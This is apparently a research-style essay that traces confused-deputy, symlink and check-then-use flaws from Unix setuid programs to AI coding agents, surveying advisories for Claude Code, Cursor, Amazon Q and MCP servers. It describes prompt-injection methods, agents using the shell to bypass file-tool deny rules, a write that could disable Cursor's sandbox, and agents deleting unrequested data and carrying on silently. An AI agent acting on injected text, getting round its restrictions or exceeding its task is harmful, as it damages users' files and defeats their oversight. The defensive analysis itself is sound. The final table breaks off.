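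The University of Toronto's *Vulnerability advisory CrackArmor* (2026) lists Ubuntu, Debian, SUSE and their derivatives as affected. Red Hat's systems and Android use the security module SELinux instead of AppArmor, and macOS and the BSD systems don't have AppArmor. The attacker needs an account on the machine or another way to run programs there.

*CrackArmor*, Abbasi's post on Qualys' blog, puts the number of affected systems at over 12.6 million. The figure comes from Qualys' own inventory service and counts business machines that run AppArmor by default. It excludes machines the service doesn't cover, and it doesn't measure how many were attacked.

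### The same mistake in 2012, 2013 and 2025

Qualys tried the attack because the policy files reminded them of three earlier flaws. The first, CVE-2012-0056, involved the pseudo-file that gives access to a process's memory on Linux. Anyone could open it, and the kernel checked permission when a process wrote to it. The kernel always allowed a process to write to its own memory.

Jason Donenfeld's *Linux Local Privilege Escalation via SUID /proc/pid/mem Write* explains how an ordinary user could exploit `su` to get root access. When asked for an account that didn't exist, `su` repeated the name in its error message. The user could put machine code in the name and connect the error output to the memory file of the process running `su`. `su` would then write the code over its own instructions, and the kernel permitted this because the process was writing to itself.

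The kernel had a safeguard against this trick. Each process had a counter that went up whenever it started a new program, and a write failed if the writer's counter didn't match the value recorded when the file was opened. But two processes could have the same value. Mike starts a child process, and the child starts a new program, which raises its counter to the value the parent's will have after the parent runs `su`. The child then opens the parent's memory file and passes the descriptor back.

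In this case, it was misleading even to assume that a descriptor stays with one object. The kernel developer Alan Cox wrote that the root cause was "late" binding. The descriptor was tied to the process, so when the process switched to running `su`, the descriptor led to the memory of `su`. He complained that the developers had reintroduced an old bug, and linked to discussions from 2002, 2004 and 2006. A similar problem was known on BSD systems by 1997, when Michael Graff described on a NetBSD mailing list how a user could open a child process's memory file before the child started `su` and still have it open afterwards.

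According to the message accompanying the fix, reproduced in Teo's *CVE request* (2012), the kernel now checks permission when the file is opened and ties the descriptor to the memory as it was then. A descriptor opened before the switch to `su` therefore still refers to the old program's memory. CERT/CC's *Linux Kernel local privilege escalation via SUID /proc/pid/mem write* (2012) mentions reports that attackers were already using the flaw.

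The second flaw, CVE-2013-1959, involved user namespaces. A pseudo-file holds the map from a namespace's user numbers to the real ones. In *Multiple Linux setuid output redirection vulnerabilities*, Lutomirski (2013) showed that Mike could open this file and get a privileged program to write the line that made him user 0. In *userns*, Johansen (2013) posted the fix for Ubuntu, which requires both the opener and the writer to have the necessary Linux capability.

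The kernel couldn't check everything when the file was opened here, because the privilege needed depends on the data written. Mike may map his own user ID without any privilege, but he needs privilege to map root's. Torvalds added a function that lets the kernel check the opener's privileges after the data arrives.

Lutomirski reported a related flaw in local sockets, which programs on one machine use to send each other messages. The kernel can attach the sender's identity to a message, and it had been recording the effective user ID instead of the real one. If Mike gave a setuid-root program a socket as its error output, the program's error messages would arrive as if root had chosen to send them.

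The third flaw was still open in 2025. `newgrp`, a setuid-root program for changing groups, included text from its caller in its error messages, and Mike could direct those messages to a pseudo-file that sets the number of the next process. Vegard Nossum, a kernel developer at Oracle, raised this in June 2025 in a discussion of a race that depended on reusing process numbers. He considered it a kernel bug, although he had fixed `newgrp`.

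According to Nossum, the ability to choose process numbers wasn't a security problem by itself, because a user can also keep starting processes until the right number comes up. He was more worried that the kernel had no general solution. He had raised the matter with the kernel's security team in February 2022 and again in June, and as far as he remembered, every patch they tested broke existing programs in some way. In July 2023 he settled for changing `newgrp`. That change fixes only one program, and Mike can look for another that prints what he wants.

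The kernel documentation's *Credentials in Linux* says that checks on an open file should use the opener's credentials, because the file may have reached a more privileged process. Cook added this explanation in 2020, three years after the AppArmor flaw appeared. But the rule only helps where developers apply it, and the AppArmor code checked the writer's credentials instead until 2026.

### Steering a program through what it inherits

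A setuid program receives more than open descriptors from its caller. In April 2002, Wietse Venema posted a list on Bugtraq of what such programs inherit, which included pending timers, resource limits and scheduling priority. Ralston (2002), in *trusting user-supplied data*, argued that programs should distrust inherited descriptors as much as any other user input.

In a discussion of a FreeBSD flaw that involved a missing descriptor, Steven Bellovin pointed out that Henry Spencer had warned about the problem in 1987. Suppose Mike closes descriptor 1 before he starts a setuid program. When the program opens a protected file, the kernel gives it the lowest free number, which is now 1. Anything the program prints for the user then goes into the protected file, even though Mike hasn't passed the program a name or an open file.

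Environment variables can have the same effect. Sudo, which lets selected users run commands as root, emails the administrator when something goes wrong. According to Todd Miller's *Sudo Security Alert* (2002), Sudo had run the mail program as root since version 1.6.0, because users could kill a mail program that ran under their own identity and so avoid the report. But the mail program still received the user's environment, except for some variables that Sudo removed as dangerous.

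One of the remaining variables, `MAIL_CONFIG`, specifies the directory where Postfix finds its configuration. Mike could set it to his own directory, and Postfix, running as root, would execute the commands in his configuration. This flaw, CVE-2002-0043, affected Sudo up to version 1.6.3p7 on machines with Postfix.

The Postfix case fits the three-part test less neatly than the AppArmor flaw. The configuration file belongs to Mike, so he can open it without a deputy. The harm comes from Postfix running the file's commands as root, much as `lpr` ran the instructions in an overlong argument. Opening the file with Mike's identity wouldn't have helped if Postfix had still run those commands as root.

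Later versions of Sudo keep the identity and the environment together. They run the mail program either as root with an environment that Sudo prepares, or as the user with the user's own environment. Each combination is safe, but Qualys used the AppArmor flaw to produce a third:

1. Mike loads a profile that denies Sudo the Linux capability for changing user IDs.
2. He sets `MAIL_CONFIG` and starts Sudo. It can't switch to the identity it uses for reading its settings, so it decides to email the administrator.
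3. Sudo tries to take on Mike's identity for the mail program and fails. It records the error and continues.
4. Postfix runs as root with Mike's environment, reads his configuration and executes his program.

Sendmail had once failed in a similar way when it lacked the same capability. Qualys' attack worked on Ubuntu Server 24.04.3 with Postfix added, but Ubuntu no longer installs Postfix by default. While writing to Sudo's maintainer, Qualys discovered that an AI tool from ZeroPath had already found the weakness. A November 2025 change makes Sudo stop if it can't switch identity before running the mail program.

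## What do these cases predict for an agent that runs commands on paths it did not choose?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do programming work on somebody's computer. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are examples. Anna types a task, such as "fix the failing test", and the agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It sends the model the task and a record of everything so far, as text.
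2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to read a file, edit one or run a shell command.
3. The agent's ordinary code carries out the request.
4. The agent adds the result to the text and starts again, until the model replies that the task is finished.

All of this runs under Anna's user ID. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared such agents with the mechanisms in operating-system textbooks and concluded that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow that authority, but they don't create a less privileged level inside the agent for work on untrusted material.

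Anna rarely names the files herself. The agent takes paths from the repository (the project's files and their history), issues (bug reports from other people), tool output such as error messages, and its own earlier steps. Strangers can write content in the repository and the issues, and through it they can influence the tool output and the paths the agent reuses.

### Who is the deputy, and who is the caller?

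The table compares the agent with `lpr`, which overwrote files through an old link in the print queue, and with binmail, which followed a link in place of a mailbox:

| Role | `lpr` | binmail | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the work | Mike, who prints a file | Mike, who sends a letter | Anna, who gives a task |
| Deputy | `lpr`, as root | binmail, as root | The agent and the commands it starts, as Anna |
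| Name | A file name in the print queue | The recipient's mailbox | A path in the project |
| Who decides where the name leads | Mike | Mike | Whoever wrote the project's files |
| Object | `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | A private file of Anna's, such as the list of keys that can log in to her account |

The analogy between these cases and the agent is inexact in three ways. First, Mike was both the caller and the attacker, whereas Anna is the caller and the victim. The agent is closer to `rcsdiff`, which also harmed the ordinary user who ran it.

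Second, Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart. The agent's file authority comes from Anna alone, but the text that directs it comes from many people.

Third, it isn't obvious which part of the agent is the deputy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assigns the role to the ordinary code that carries out requests, and treats the model as an untrusted parser of the text it receives. This fits the link attacks well. If Anna asks for an update to `docs/notes.md` and `docs` is a link that a stranger created, the code will open the wrong file even if the model does everything right.

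That example meets all three parts of the test for a confused deputy if the stranger counts as the caller, as Mike did with his link at `/tmp/report`. The stranger has no authority over Anna's files, he decides which one the agent opens, and the `open` request contains a path and nothing about him. If the agent behaves like the Unix deputies, six predictions follow.

### Prediction 1: Links will defeat tools that check a path as text

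Suppose the agent's file tool may write only inside `/home/anna/project` and enforces this by checking the start of the path. The path `/home/anna/project/docs/notes.md` passes even if `docs` is a symlink to a directory outside the project. Hardy rejected this kind of check because a name doesn't contain the information the check needs.

A more careful tool resolves the path, confirms that the result is inside the project and then opens it by name. That stops a link that was there from the start, but the check and the open still each look up a name, as in xterm. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) makes the same point about agents, that resolving the path once is not enough if anything can change the directories before the open.

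| How the tool checks | Link present from the start | Link added after the check | Hard link to a protected file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the text of the path | Opens the target | Opens the target | Opens the file |
| Resolves the path, then opens it by name | Refuses | Opens the target | Opens the file |
| Walks from an open directory and refuses every link | Refuses | Refuses | Opens the file, unless it also checks the link count |

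Commey's own design uses the third method and asks for human approval before reading a file with several hard links. It also ignores letter case, because `.ENV` and `.env` are the same file on a Mac's default file system.

The prediction also applies to a person who approves a request. If the dialog shows only a path, Anna checks the name but not the file it leads to. Commey therefore ties each approval to the file the path led to at the time of approval, and lets the agent use that approval only once.

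### Prediction 2: The attacker won't need an account on the machine

Mike always needed an account to create a link or start a program, but an agent's user brings the links in herself. Git stores a symbolic link as an entry containing the target's path, and recreates the link when she downloads the repository. Archives can contain links too.

This also undermines Bishop and Dilger's test of whether a path is trustworthy. After a download, Anna owns every directory in the project and nobody else can write there, so the path passes even though a stranger chose its contents. He made that choice before the interval between check and use began, and Anna's own command carried it out.

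The stranger has some handicaps that Mike didn't. He must guess where the target is, since the kernel doesn't expand `~` inside a link. If Anna keeps the project directly in her home directory, a link there to `../.ssh/authorized_keys` reaches her login keys, but if the project is one directory deeper, the same link doesn't reach them. He also can't watch the program and switch the link at the right moment.

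The agent can remove both handicaps, because a stranger who gets it to follow an instruction in an issue can have it look up the path and create the link itself. Commey notes that agents "can be steered into constructing the aliases themselves", and that an agent may run a program that changes the directory tree.

### Prediction 3: The Linux link rule won't stop the attack

Cook's rule lets a process follow any link that belongs to the same user, so it didn't protect Anna from the stranger's archive. It wouldn't protect her from a link in a downloaded repository either, because she owns both the link and the agent's process.

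The table assumes that the protection is on:

| The agent runs as | The link | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Hers, in a project in her home directory | Owner and process match | Follows it |
| Anna | Hers, unpacked straight into `/tmp` | Owner and process match | Follows it |
| A separate account, `agent` | Anna's, in a project directory that `agent` may enter | The directory isn't a shared sticky one | Follows it, then checks whether `agent` may open the target |
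| A separate account, `agent` | Anna's, unpacked straight into `/tmp` | No test allows it | Denied |

The link rule stops only the last case. In the third, Anna's private files are safe because the agent doesn't have permission to access them.

The rule for hard links doesn't help either, because it lets users link to files they own. A command that the agent runs as Anna can make a hard link inside the project to any of her files on the same file system.

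### Prediction 4: Dropping privileges won't help

The best repair for xterm was to open the log with the caller's identity. An agent already opens files with its caller's identity, because its real, effective and saved user IDs are all Anna's. `setresuid` therefore has no privileges to drop, and the stranger has no user ID for the agent to switch to.

Opening the file in a child process makes no difference, because the child would still run as Anna. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in agents that start helper agents, which inherit their parent's permissions.

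Some proposals would apply the Unix repair directly to agents. In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no privileges on Anna's computer, so an agent that followed this rule literally could not edit her project after reading a file the stranger wrote.

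The remaining option is to create a second, smaller authority from outside, such as a separate account or a kernel sandbox that can reach only the project. This limits which files a link can expose, but the stranger can still reach everything inside the limit, as with `openat2`.

### Prediction 5: The attack window will last seconds, minutes or longer

An agent that checks a file with one tool call and uses it with another sends the first result to a model and waits for a reply before making the second call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between two such calls in a simulated office-chat workspace. That is more than half a million times as long as the 3 microseconds that `access` and `open` took on Linux.

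When Lilienthal and Hong combined the two calls into one tool, the gap shrank to 0.07 seconds. This helps, but the maze attack showed that attackers can still exploit a shorter window, and 0.07 seconds is very long by the standards of those experiments.

The window will be longer still when a program waits for a person. SunOS `passwd` waited while the user typed a new password, and an agent may wait for a user to return from lunch and approve a command. Agents also resume old sessions and keep notes about earlier ones. A note may still list `/tmp/build` as the agent's working directory after a temporary-file cleaner has deleted it and another user has created a new directory with the same name, as happened with `snap-confine`.

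A long window matters only if something can act during it, such as another user in a shared directory, a background process that an earlier command left running, or a second agent in the same project. An attack through a link that came with the repository works without a window. Commey's design does not let the programs it starts create further processes, so none of them can still be running when the next request arrives.

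### Prediction 6: Repairing one tool will leave the others exposed

The flaw in Sun's `passwd` was also in `yppasswd`. The problem is worse for an agent, which can run almost any program on the machine. Even if its file tool resolves paths safely, `cp notes.md docs/` still writes the copy to another directory if `docs` is a symlink to it. `tar`, the shell's `>` and any script the model writes also do their own path resolution. Li and colleagues report that an agent can use the shell to make a write that its file tool refused.

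A list of permitted commands doesn't solve this. Commey points out that git has options that write files, and that an interpreter such as Python accepts any program as an argument, so no check on its arguments can make it safe. The restriction has to apply to every process the agent starts, so the kernel has to enforce it.

Even a perfect restriction of that kind doesn't apply to programs outside the sandbox. An editor may run a task it finds in the project when Anna opens the folder, and git may run commands from a repository's configuration, so the agent only has to write the file. Red Hat's `logrotate` had the same weakness when it wrote commands to `/tmp` for a root shell to run, and exploiting it didn't require a link either.

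### Where an agent differs from `lpr`

Programs like `lpr` and sendmail were fixed code, so Bishop and Dilger could search sendmail's source for pairs of calls that might race. An agent's sequence of calls doesn't exist until the model produces it, and the same task may lead to a different sequence next time. Lilienthal and Hong note that the older defences assume deterministic code, fixed interfaces and a well-defined path of execution. Because the sequence varies, an attacker may also need several attempts to make an agent do something that `lpr` did every time.

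The model may also notice the attack. A directory listing shows that `docs` is a link and where it points, and a model that reads the listing can stop and ask Anna. The setuid programs in the earlier cases could do this only if their programmers had written the check. But a listing checks the path by name, so the path can still change before the model's command uses it, and nothing requires the model to look at a listing first.

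Agents can also do damage without an attacker. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic instructions. If Anna has linked a build folder to shared data, an agent that tidies up without being asked could delete that data, much as `lprm` emptied users' files in 1983. A defence that looks only for hostile links will miss this.

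The largest difference is that the attacker can supply a reason as well as a file name. `lpr` took only a file name, but a stranger can tell an agent that the file is out of date, that the task requires the change, or that Anna has already agreed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email in which the attacker told the reader's assistant that it had "full authorization". The attack worked half the time in testing with one particular user request.

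Presenting a forbidden action as part of the user's task can change how often a model attempts it. Mellafe Zuvic compared this framing with a crude demand for the same action. The share of trials in which the model attempted the action rose from 0% to 57% for gemma-3-12b-it and from 28% to 100% for glm-4.7, but fell from 24% to 4% for a Latin American model tested in Spanish. None of these trials tested links, and they counted attempts rather than successful thefts.

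*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) kept one command for stealing a file and changed only the words around it, using 212 templates hidden in web pages that an agent was asked to summarise. The attack succeeded more often when the model's internal state was closer to its response to the user's own words. File permissions have no equivalent of this, because a message to root doesn't give its sender root's identity, however well it imitates one from the administrator.

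### Is persuasion by text a confused deputy problem?

When a stranger's text changes what an agent does, researchers call it indirect prompt injection. Many of them describe it as a confused deputy problem, but there is a serious objection. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, keep the two apart:

- A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent may access a resource, the logged-in user may not, and the agent accesses it for him anyway. Their example is a user who asks a company's agent for everybody's salary.
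- Indirect prompt injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

Under the first definition, a coding agent that has only Anna's authority can't be her confused deputy, because it can't open anything that she can't. She resembles the victim of a Trojan horse. *Silent Egress* (2026) accepts the label but describes the agent as confused about what its master intended, rather than about which master it served, as in the traditional case.

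The reply is that the definition leaves out the person who chose the object. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call injection a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the same problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that the content has no authority of its own because the author of a web page may decide what the page contains but isn't entitled to redefine the reader's task.

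Measured against the three-part test, some injections are confused deputy attacks and others aren't:

| What happens | Three-part test | Siu and colleagues' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Anna asks for new notes, and the notes file is a stranger's link to her login keys | Confused deputy | Neither, unless a link counts as an instruction |
| An issue tells the agent to add a key to her login file, and it does | Confused deputy | Indirect prompt injection |
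| A web page persuades the agent to put a security hole in the file Anna asked it to edit | Not a confused deputy, since the stranger influences the content and not the choice of file | Indirect prompt injection |
| A user without access asks a company's agent for salary records and gets them | Confused deputy | Confused deputy |

The first row counts most against the objection, because it is the most direct continuation of the Unix cases and nobody has persuaded the model of anything. The third counts most against the reply, since it resembles the web server that passes hostile text to its database, and limiting the agent to the right file would not prevent it.

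The two sides also disagree about what the label implies for repairs. David C recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that classical confused deputies can be fixed but language models perhaps never will be, because a model only predicts the next piece of text and doesn't separate instructions from data. He would concentrate on limiting the damage with ordinary code.

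Of Hardy's two repairs, capabilities hold up better under that argument. The hat switch requires the deputy to know whose business it is doing at each moment, and a persuaded model no longer knows this. Capabilities don't require that knowledge. If Anna's launcher gives the agent access only to the project directory, a stranger may convince the model that it should edit her login keys, but the agent can't open them.

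This works only as long as the model can't expand its own permissions. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from model output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts a request could also corrupt the permission. That rules out the convenience of letting the agent infer from Anna's request and the files it has read which other directories it will need.

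## Have the predictions held in the agents built so far?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, at least six security advisories described coding agents, or tools made for them, that followed a symbolic link to a file they should have left alone. These flaws support the prediction about path checks. The evidence for a long attack window is weaker because it comes from office tasks and web pages instead of files.

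### Links that led out of the permitted files

Agents can reach files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. MCP's reference file server, a program that reads and writes files for a model, should access only the directories the user has allowed. Two advisories from July 2025 describe ways to get around this restriction.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes a server that accepted any path whose text began with the path of an allowed directory. If Anna allowed `/home/anna/project`, the server would also accept `/home/anna/project-old/notes`, which is in a different directory. Exploiting this flaw doesn't require a symlink.

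NVD's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) concerns links inside an allowed directory that led to files outside it. The server tried to resolve links, but according to the entry *CVE-2025-53109* in the security company Wiz's database, it handled errors badly, so a path could get past the check when resolution failed.

Miggo, another security company, also describes a race in the server's functions for writing files. The functions checked a path and then wrote to it by name, which gave an attacker time to put a link there. The repaired server uses exclusive creation for new files. To change an existing file, it writes a temporary file and renames it over the old one, which replaces a link instead of following it. Both methods protect only the last component of the path.

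Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write deny rules for files it must not open. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), versions before 1.0.120 ignored symbolic links when checking these rules, so the agent could open a forbidden file through a link. Four months later, MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) described the same effect in versions before 2.1.7. Neither entry explains why the earlier fix wasn't enough. Sun had also needed a second patch for the deletion flaws in `lpd`.

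A deny rule is the kind of check Hardy rejected when he considered making the compiler refuse `(SYSX)BILL`. It forbids only one name for the file, so a link can still reach the file under another name.

Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, runs as a plugin in several code editors. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that the program behind these plugins didn't check where symbolic links led. If a user opened a project that contained a malicious link, the assistant could reach a file outside the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) adds that it could write there. Version 1.69.0 of the program added the check.

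### Checks that failed open

Before its built-in agent wrote a file, the code editor Cursor resolved any links in the path and confirmed that the real path was inside the project. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), versions before 3.0 fell back to the original path if this step failed, then wrote to it without asking the user, following any links in it.

Cursor runs the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, but a write outside the project could replace the program that sets up the sandbox, so that later commands ran unsandboxed. The entry gives the flaw a score of 9.3 out of 10, while the 2026 deny-rule flaw in Claude Code has a score of only 2.3.

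None of the six predictions covers a check that allows the operation when its result is inconclusive, although an early `su` and Sudo both had this flaw. `openat2` avoids it by refusing the operation in that case.

| Tool | What it checked | What it then used | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP file server, CVE-2025-53110 | Whether the path began with the name of an allowed directory | A file in another directory with a similar name | The server no longer accepts a partial match |
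| MCP file server, CVE-2025-53109 | Where a link led, unless an error occurred | The file at the end of the link | An error no longer lets the path through |
| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59829 and CVE-2026-25724 | Whether a deny rule covered the name | The file at the end of the link | Deny rules also apply through links, after two repairs |
| Amazon Q, CVE-2026-12958 | Not where the link led | The file at the end of the link | The program checks links |
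| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | The real path, if it could work it out | The original path, links included | A failed check no longer permits the write |

Except for the one on the MCP server's race, the advisories list the version that contains the fix but don't explain how the fix works. None of them mentions `openat2` or walking the path through open directory descriptors, so it is unclear whether the repaired tools would block a symlink created after the check.

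An attacker doesn't need an account to exploit most of these flaws. MITRE's record for Claude Code rates the attack as possible over a network, without privileges, if the user takes an ordinary action. In the Cursor entry, a "malicious agent" creates the link itself after a harmless request from the user, as Commey had warned an agent might.

Repairing the MCP reference server didn't protect other servers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18953* (August 2026) reported that a different MCP server, which runs jobs that convert old code, could write files outside its intended directory. The bulletin attributes this to a badly restricted path and doesn't mention links.

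### A fixed name in `/tmp`

Agents have also repeated the older mistake with temporary files. According to the security company Rapid7, Claude Code's `/copy` command always wrote the model's responses to `/tmp/claude/response.md`, without protecting against links. Everyone on the machine could read the file, which might contain passwords or other secrets. Another user could also plant a link there to make Claude Code overwrite a file with the response. OSV's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) scores the flaw 4.4 out of 10.

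This was an old-fashioned attack that needed an account on the machine and a more privileged user to run the command. Attacker and victim therefore had different user IDs, so the traditional fixes, `mkstemp` or a private directory, would work. Linux's link rule is less reliable here because it checks only the directory that contains the link. It protects `/tmp` itself, but not a subdirectory that another user has created with ordinary permissions.

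The flaw appeared in version 2.1.59 and lasted until 2.1.128.

### What did the user agree to?

In July 2026, researchers at Wiz reported that the approval prompts of several coding agents could show a different file from the one the agent would write, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. This sometimes happened even when the model had recognised the symlink. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the problem critical or high severity and fixed it, while Anthropic rejected the report. ITPro found no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

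Anthropic's reason was that the user had agreed twice, by trusting the directory at the start of the session and by approving the file operation when Claude Code asked. The company still added a warning for users around the time Wiz published, and Claude Code has resolved links since version 2.1.173.

Wiz reasoned that a person's approval has to be "truly right, not just formally present". If Anna sees only the name of a harmless settings file, she hasn't approved a change to her login keys. AWS's bulletin sets the boundary at the edge of the project, so a link that crosses it counts as a flaw whatever the user clicked.

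Anthropic's position fits the flaws in Claude Code that did receive advisories. In the deny-rule flaws, Claude Code overrode the user's refusal. Rashidi describes two more, in which Claude Code ran a project's code, or let a malicious project steal data such as login keys for Anthropic's service, before the user had said whether to trust the project. In all these cases, Claude Code acted against the user's decision or without waiting for it.

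AWS took a broader view of what counts as a vulnerability in its own product. CVE-2026-12957, the other flaw in its June bulletin, let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically, but only if the user chose to trust the project at the editor's prompt. AWS still called it a vulnerability and fixed it.

So the dispute is about what trusting a directory means. It could mean that Anna accepts everything the project's files may cause, including where its links lead, in which case she allowed what the agent did. Or it could mean that the agent may work only on the files in that directory. The second is closer to the question in the prompt, and she can't be expected to inspect every link in a downloaded project before trusting it.

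Anthropic's argument is stronger when Anna also asks the agent to build the project or run its tests. Unless a sandbox confines it, the project's code then runs with her authority and can reach her files without a link.

The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, also had to define what counted as a vulnerability. According to Rashidi, contestants had to use something they controlled, such as a repository, to cross a security boundary during ordinary use of an agent. Attacks didn't count if they only persuaded the model with text or relied on modes that switch off permission checks. Contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about. The contest rules don't settle the argument about prompts, because they leave open whether a user's click moves the security boundary.

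### How often does a check go stale?

Only two of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey deal mainly with races between a check and a use. Lilienthal and Hong looked for such races in AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, chat, travel and office accounts. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66 of the original 97.

They then examined each task by hand and labelled it as exposed if an early call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a calendar and then book it. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks as exposed.

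With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, they tried three defences, separately and together:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rephrases the user's request to discourage a check followed by a separate use | Exposed plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | GPT-4o decides beforehand which pairs of tools could race, and a monitor stops the agent when such a pair comes up | It detected 25% of exposed sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the plans GPT-4o made |
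| Fusing tools | One tool makes both calls, without consulting the model in between | The average window in the chat tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three | | Executed runs with an exposed sequence fell from 12% to 8%, and the average window from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the fall from 12% to 8% is only a drop from about eight tasks to about five.

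The monitor has the same difficulty as Bishop and Dilger's prototype, which couldn't determine the purpose of the first call in a pair. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates exposed from safe sequences, where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.62 on the benchmark's solutions and 0.57 on GPT-4o's plans. Lilienthal and Hong blamed the poor detection on the fact that GPT-4o saw only the tools' descriptions, while their own labels also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

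The experiment shows that ordinary tasks often contain a check and a later use, and that the model's thinking time accounts for most of the gap between them. But nobody attacked the agents. The exposed tasks are those where a change during the gap could have caused harm, and none of them involved links or path resolution. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, and they may plan their calls differently and take more or less time between them.

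### Attacks on agents that use web pages

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out attacks through web pages on agents that look at a page, ask a model what to do and then click or type. They assumed that the attacker controls the page and can change it after the agent looks but before it acts, and has no access to the user's computer.

They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real web sites. Seven of the agents clicked at a position on the screen, and three acted on a particular element of the page, such as a specific button:

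| What changes after the agent looks | Seven agents that click at a position | Three agents that act on an element |
|---|---|---|
| The layout, for example when a pop-up covers a link | All did the wrong thing | None did the wrong thing |
| Information, for example when a price rises above the user's limit | All did the wrong thing | All did the wrong thing |
| Validity, for example when a one-time code expires | All failed | All failed |

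In the first row, a position behaves like a path name, and a reference to an element behaves like a file descriptor. If the element disappears, an action that uses the reference usually fails instead of landing on something else. The second row also has a Unix counterpart, since a descriptor doesn't stop others from changing the file's contents.

Jiang and colleagues then added a check to OpenAI's sample agent, one of the seven. The browser records changes to the page while the model is planning. Just before the agent acts, the check reads this record and stops the action if anything relevant has changed. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The attack succeeded in every case without the check and in none with it. Telling the model to watch for changes made no measurable difference.

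The check reduced the window from about 10 seconds, which Jiang and colleagues assumed was a typical planning time, to 0.13 seconds. They argued that an attacker couldn't predict when this short interval would occur. Dean and Hu's random delays relied on a similar argument, which failed once attackers could see which call was in progress. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that some risk remains, and suggested that browsers could let an agent submit an action to be carried out only if a given condition still holds. This would combine the check with the click, just as opening a file under the caller's identity combines the permission check with the open.

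Their figures cover attacks but not how many tasks the agents finished. Many sites change for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and the check may then stop the agent unnecessarily.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports cover 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The paper classes 158 as incidents that caused harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

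In 42% of the 207 incidents and attacks, the harm reached beyond the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users couldn't recover everything they had lost. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

Only 21 of the 290 reports involved a model following instructions that somebody had hidden in a file, issue or web page. In 130 reports the model simply did something the user hadn't wanted, such as deleting all the project's code when asked to remove only the files it had created. A defence against hostile links would not have prevented most of these.

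The reports support the prediction that fixing one tool leaves the others exposed. In 77 of them, the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on its file tools, such as by reading a forbidden file with `cat`. In another 52, a filter checked the text of a command instead of its effect on files. For example, blocking `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file with a Python script.

Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes in six agents, which restrict every command that the agent runs in the shell:

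| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI and Cursor | On by default, but the agent may offer to run a failed command again without it |
| Claude Code and VS Code Copilot | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Gemini CLI | Off unless the user turns it on |
| OpenCode | None |

The sandbox is the closest these agents come to the kernel-enforced restriction that the Unix cases support. In 41 reports, it either blocked legitimate work, such as building the project, or let the agent damage files inside the boundary. Repeated offers to run commands without the sandbox led some users to turn it off altogether.

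Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's files and applies its rules to every access, whichever command makes it. It keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, so the user reviews a list of changed files instead of a command. This could also help with links, because the list should show that Anna's login keys have changed even if the agent used another name for the file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS.

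We can't tell from the 290 reports how common link attacks are. They include only what people chose to make public, 205 of them come from GitHub, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. The classification also has no category for links. An agent labelled the reports, although Zhong and colleagues labelled the first 100 by hand and reviewed the rest.

### The outcome for each prediction

| Prediction | Outcome | Evidence | What is missing |
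|---|---|---|---|
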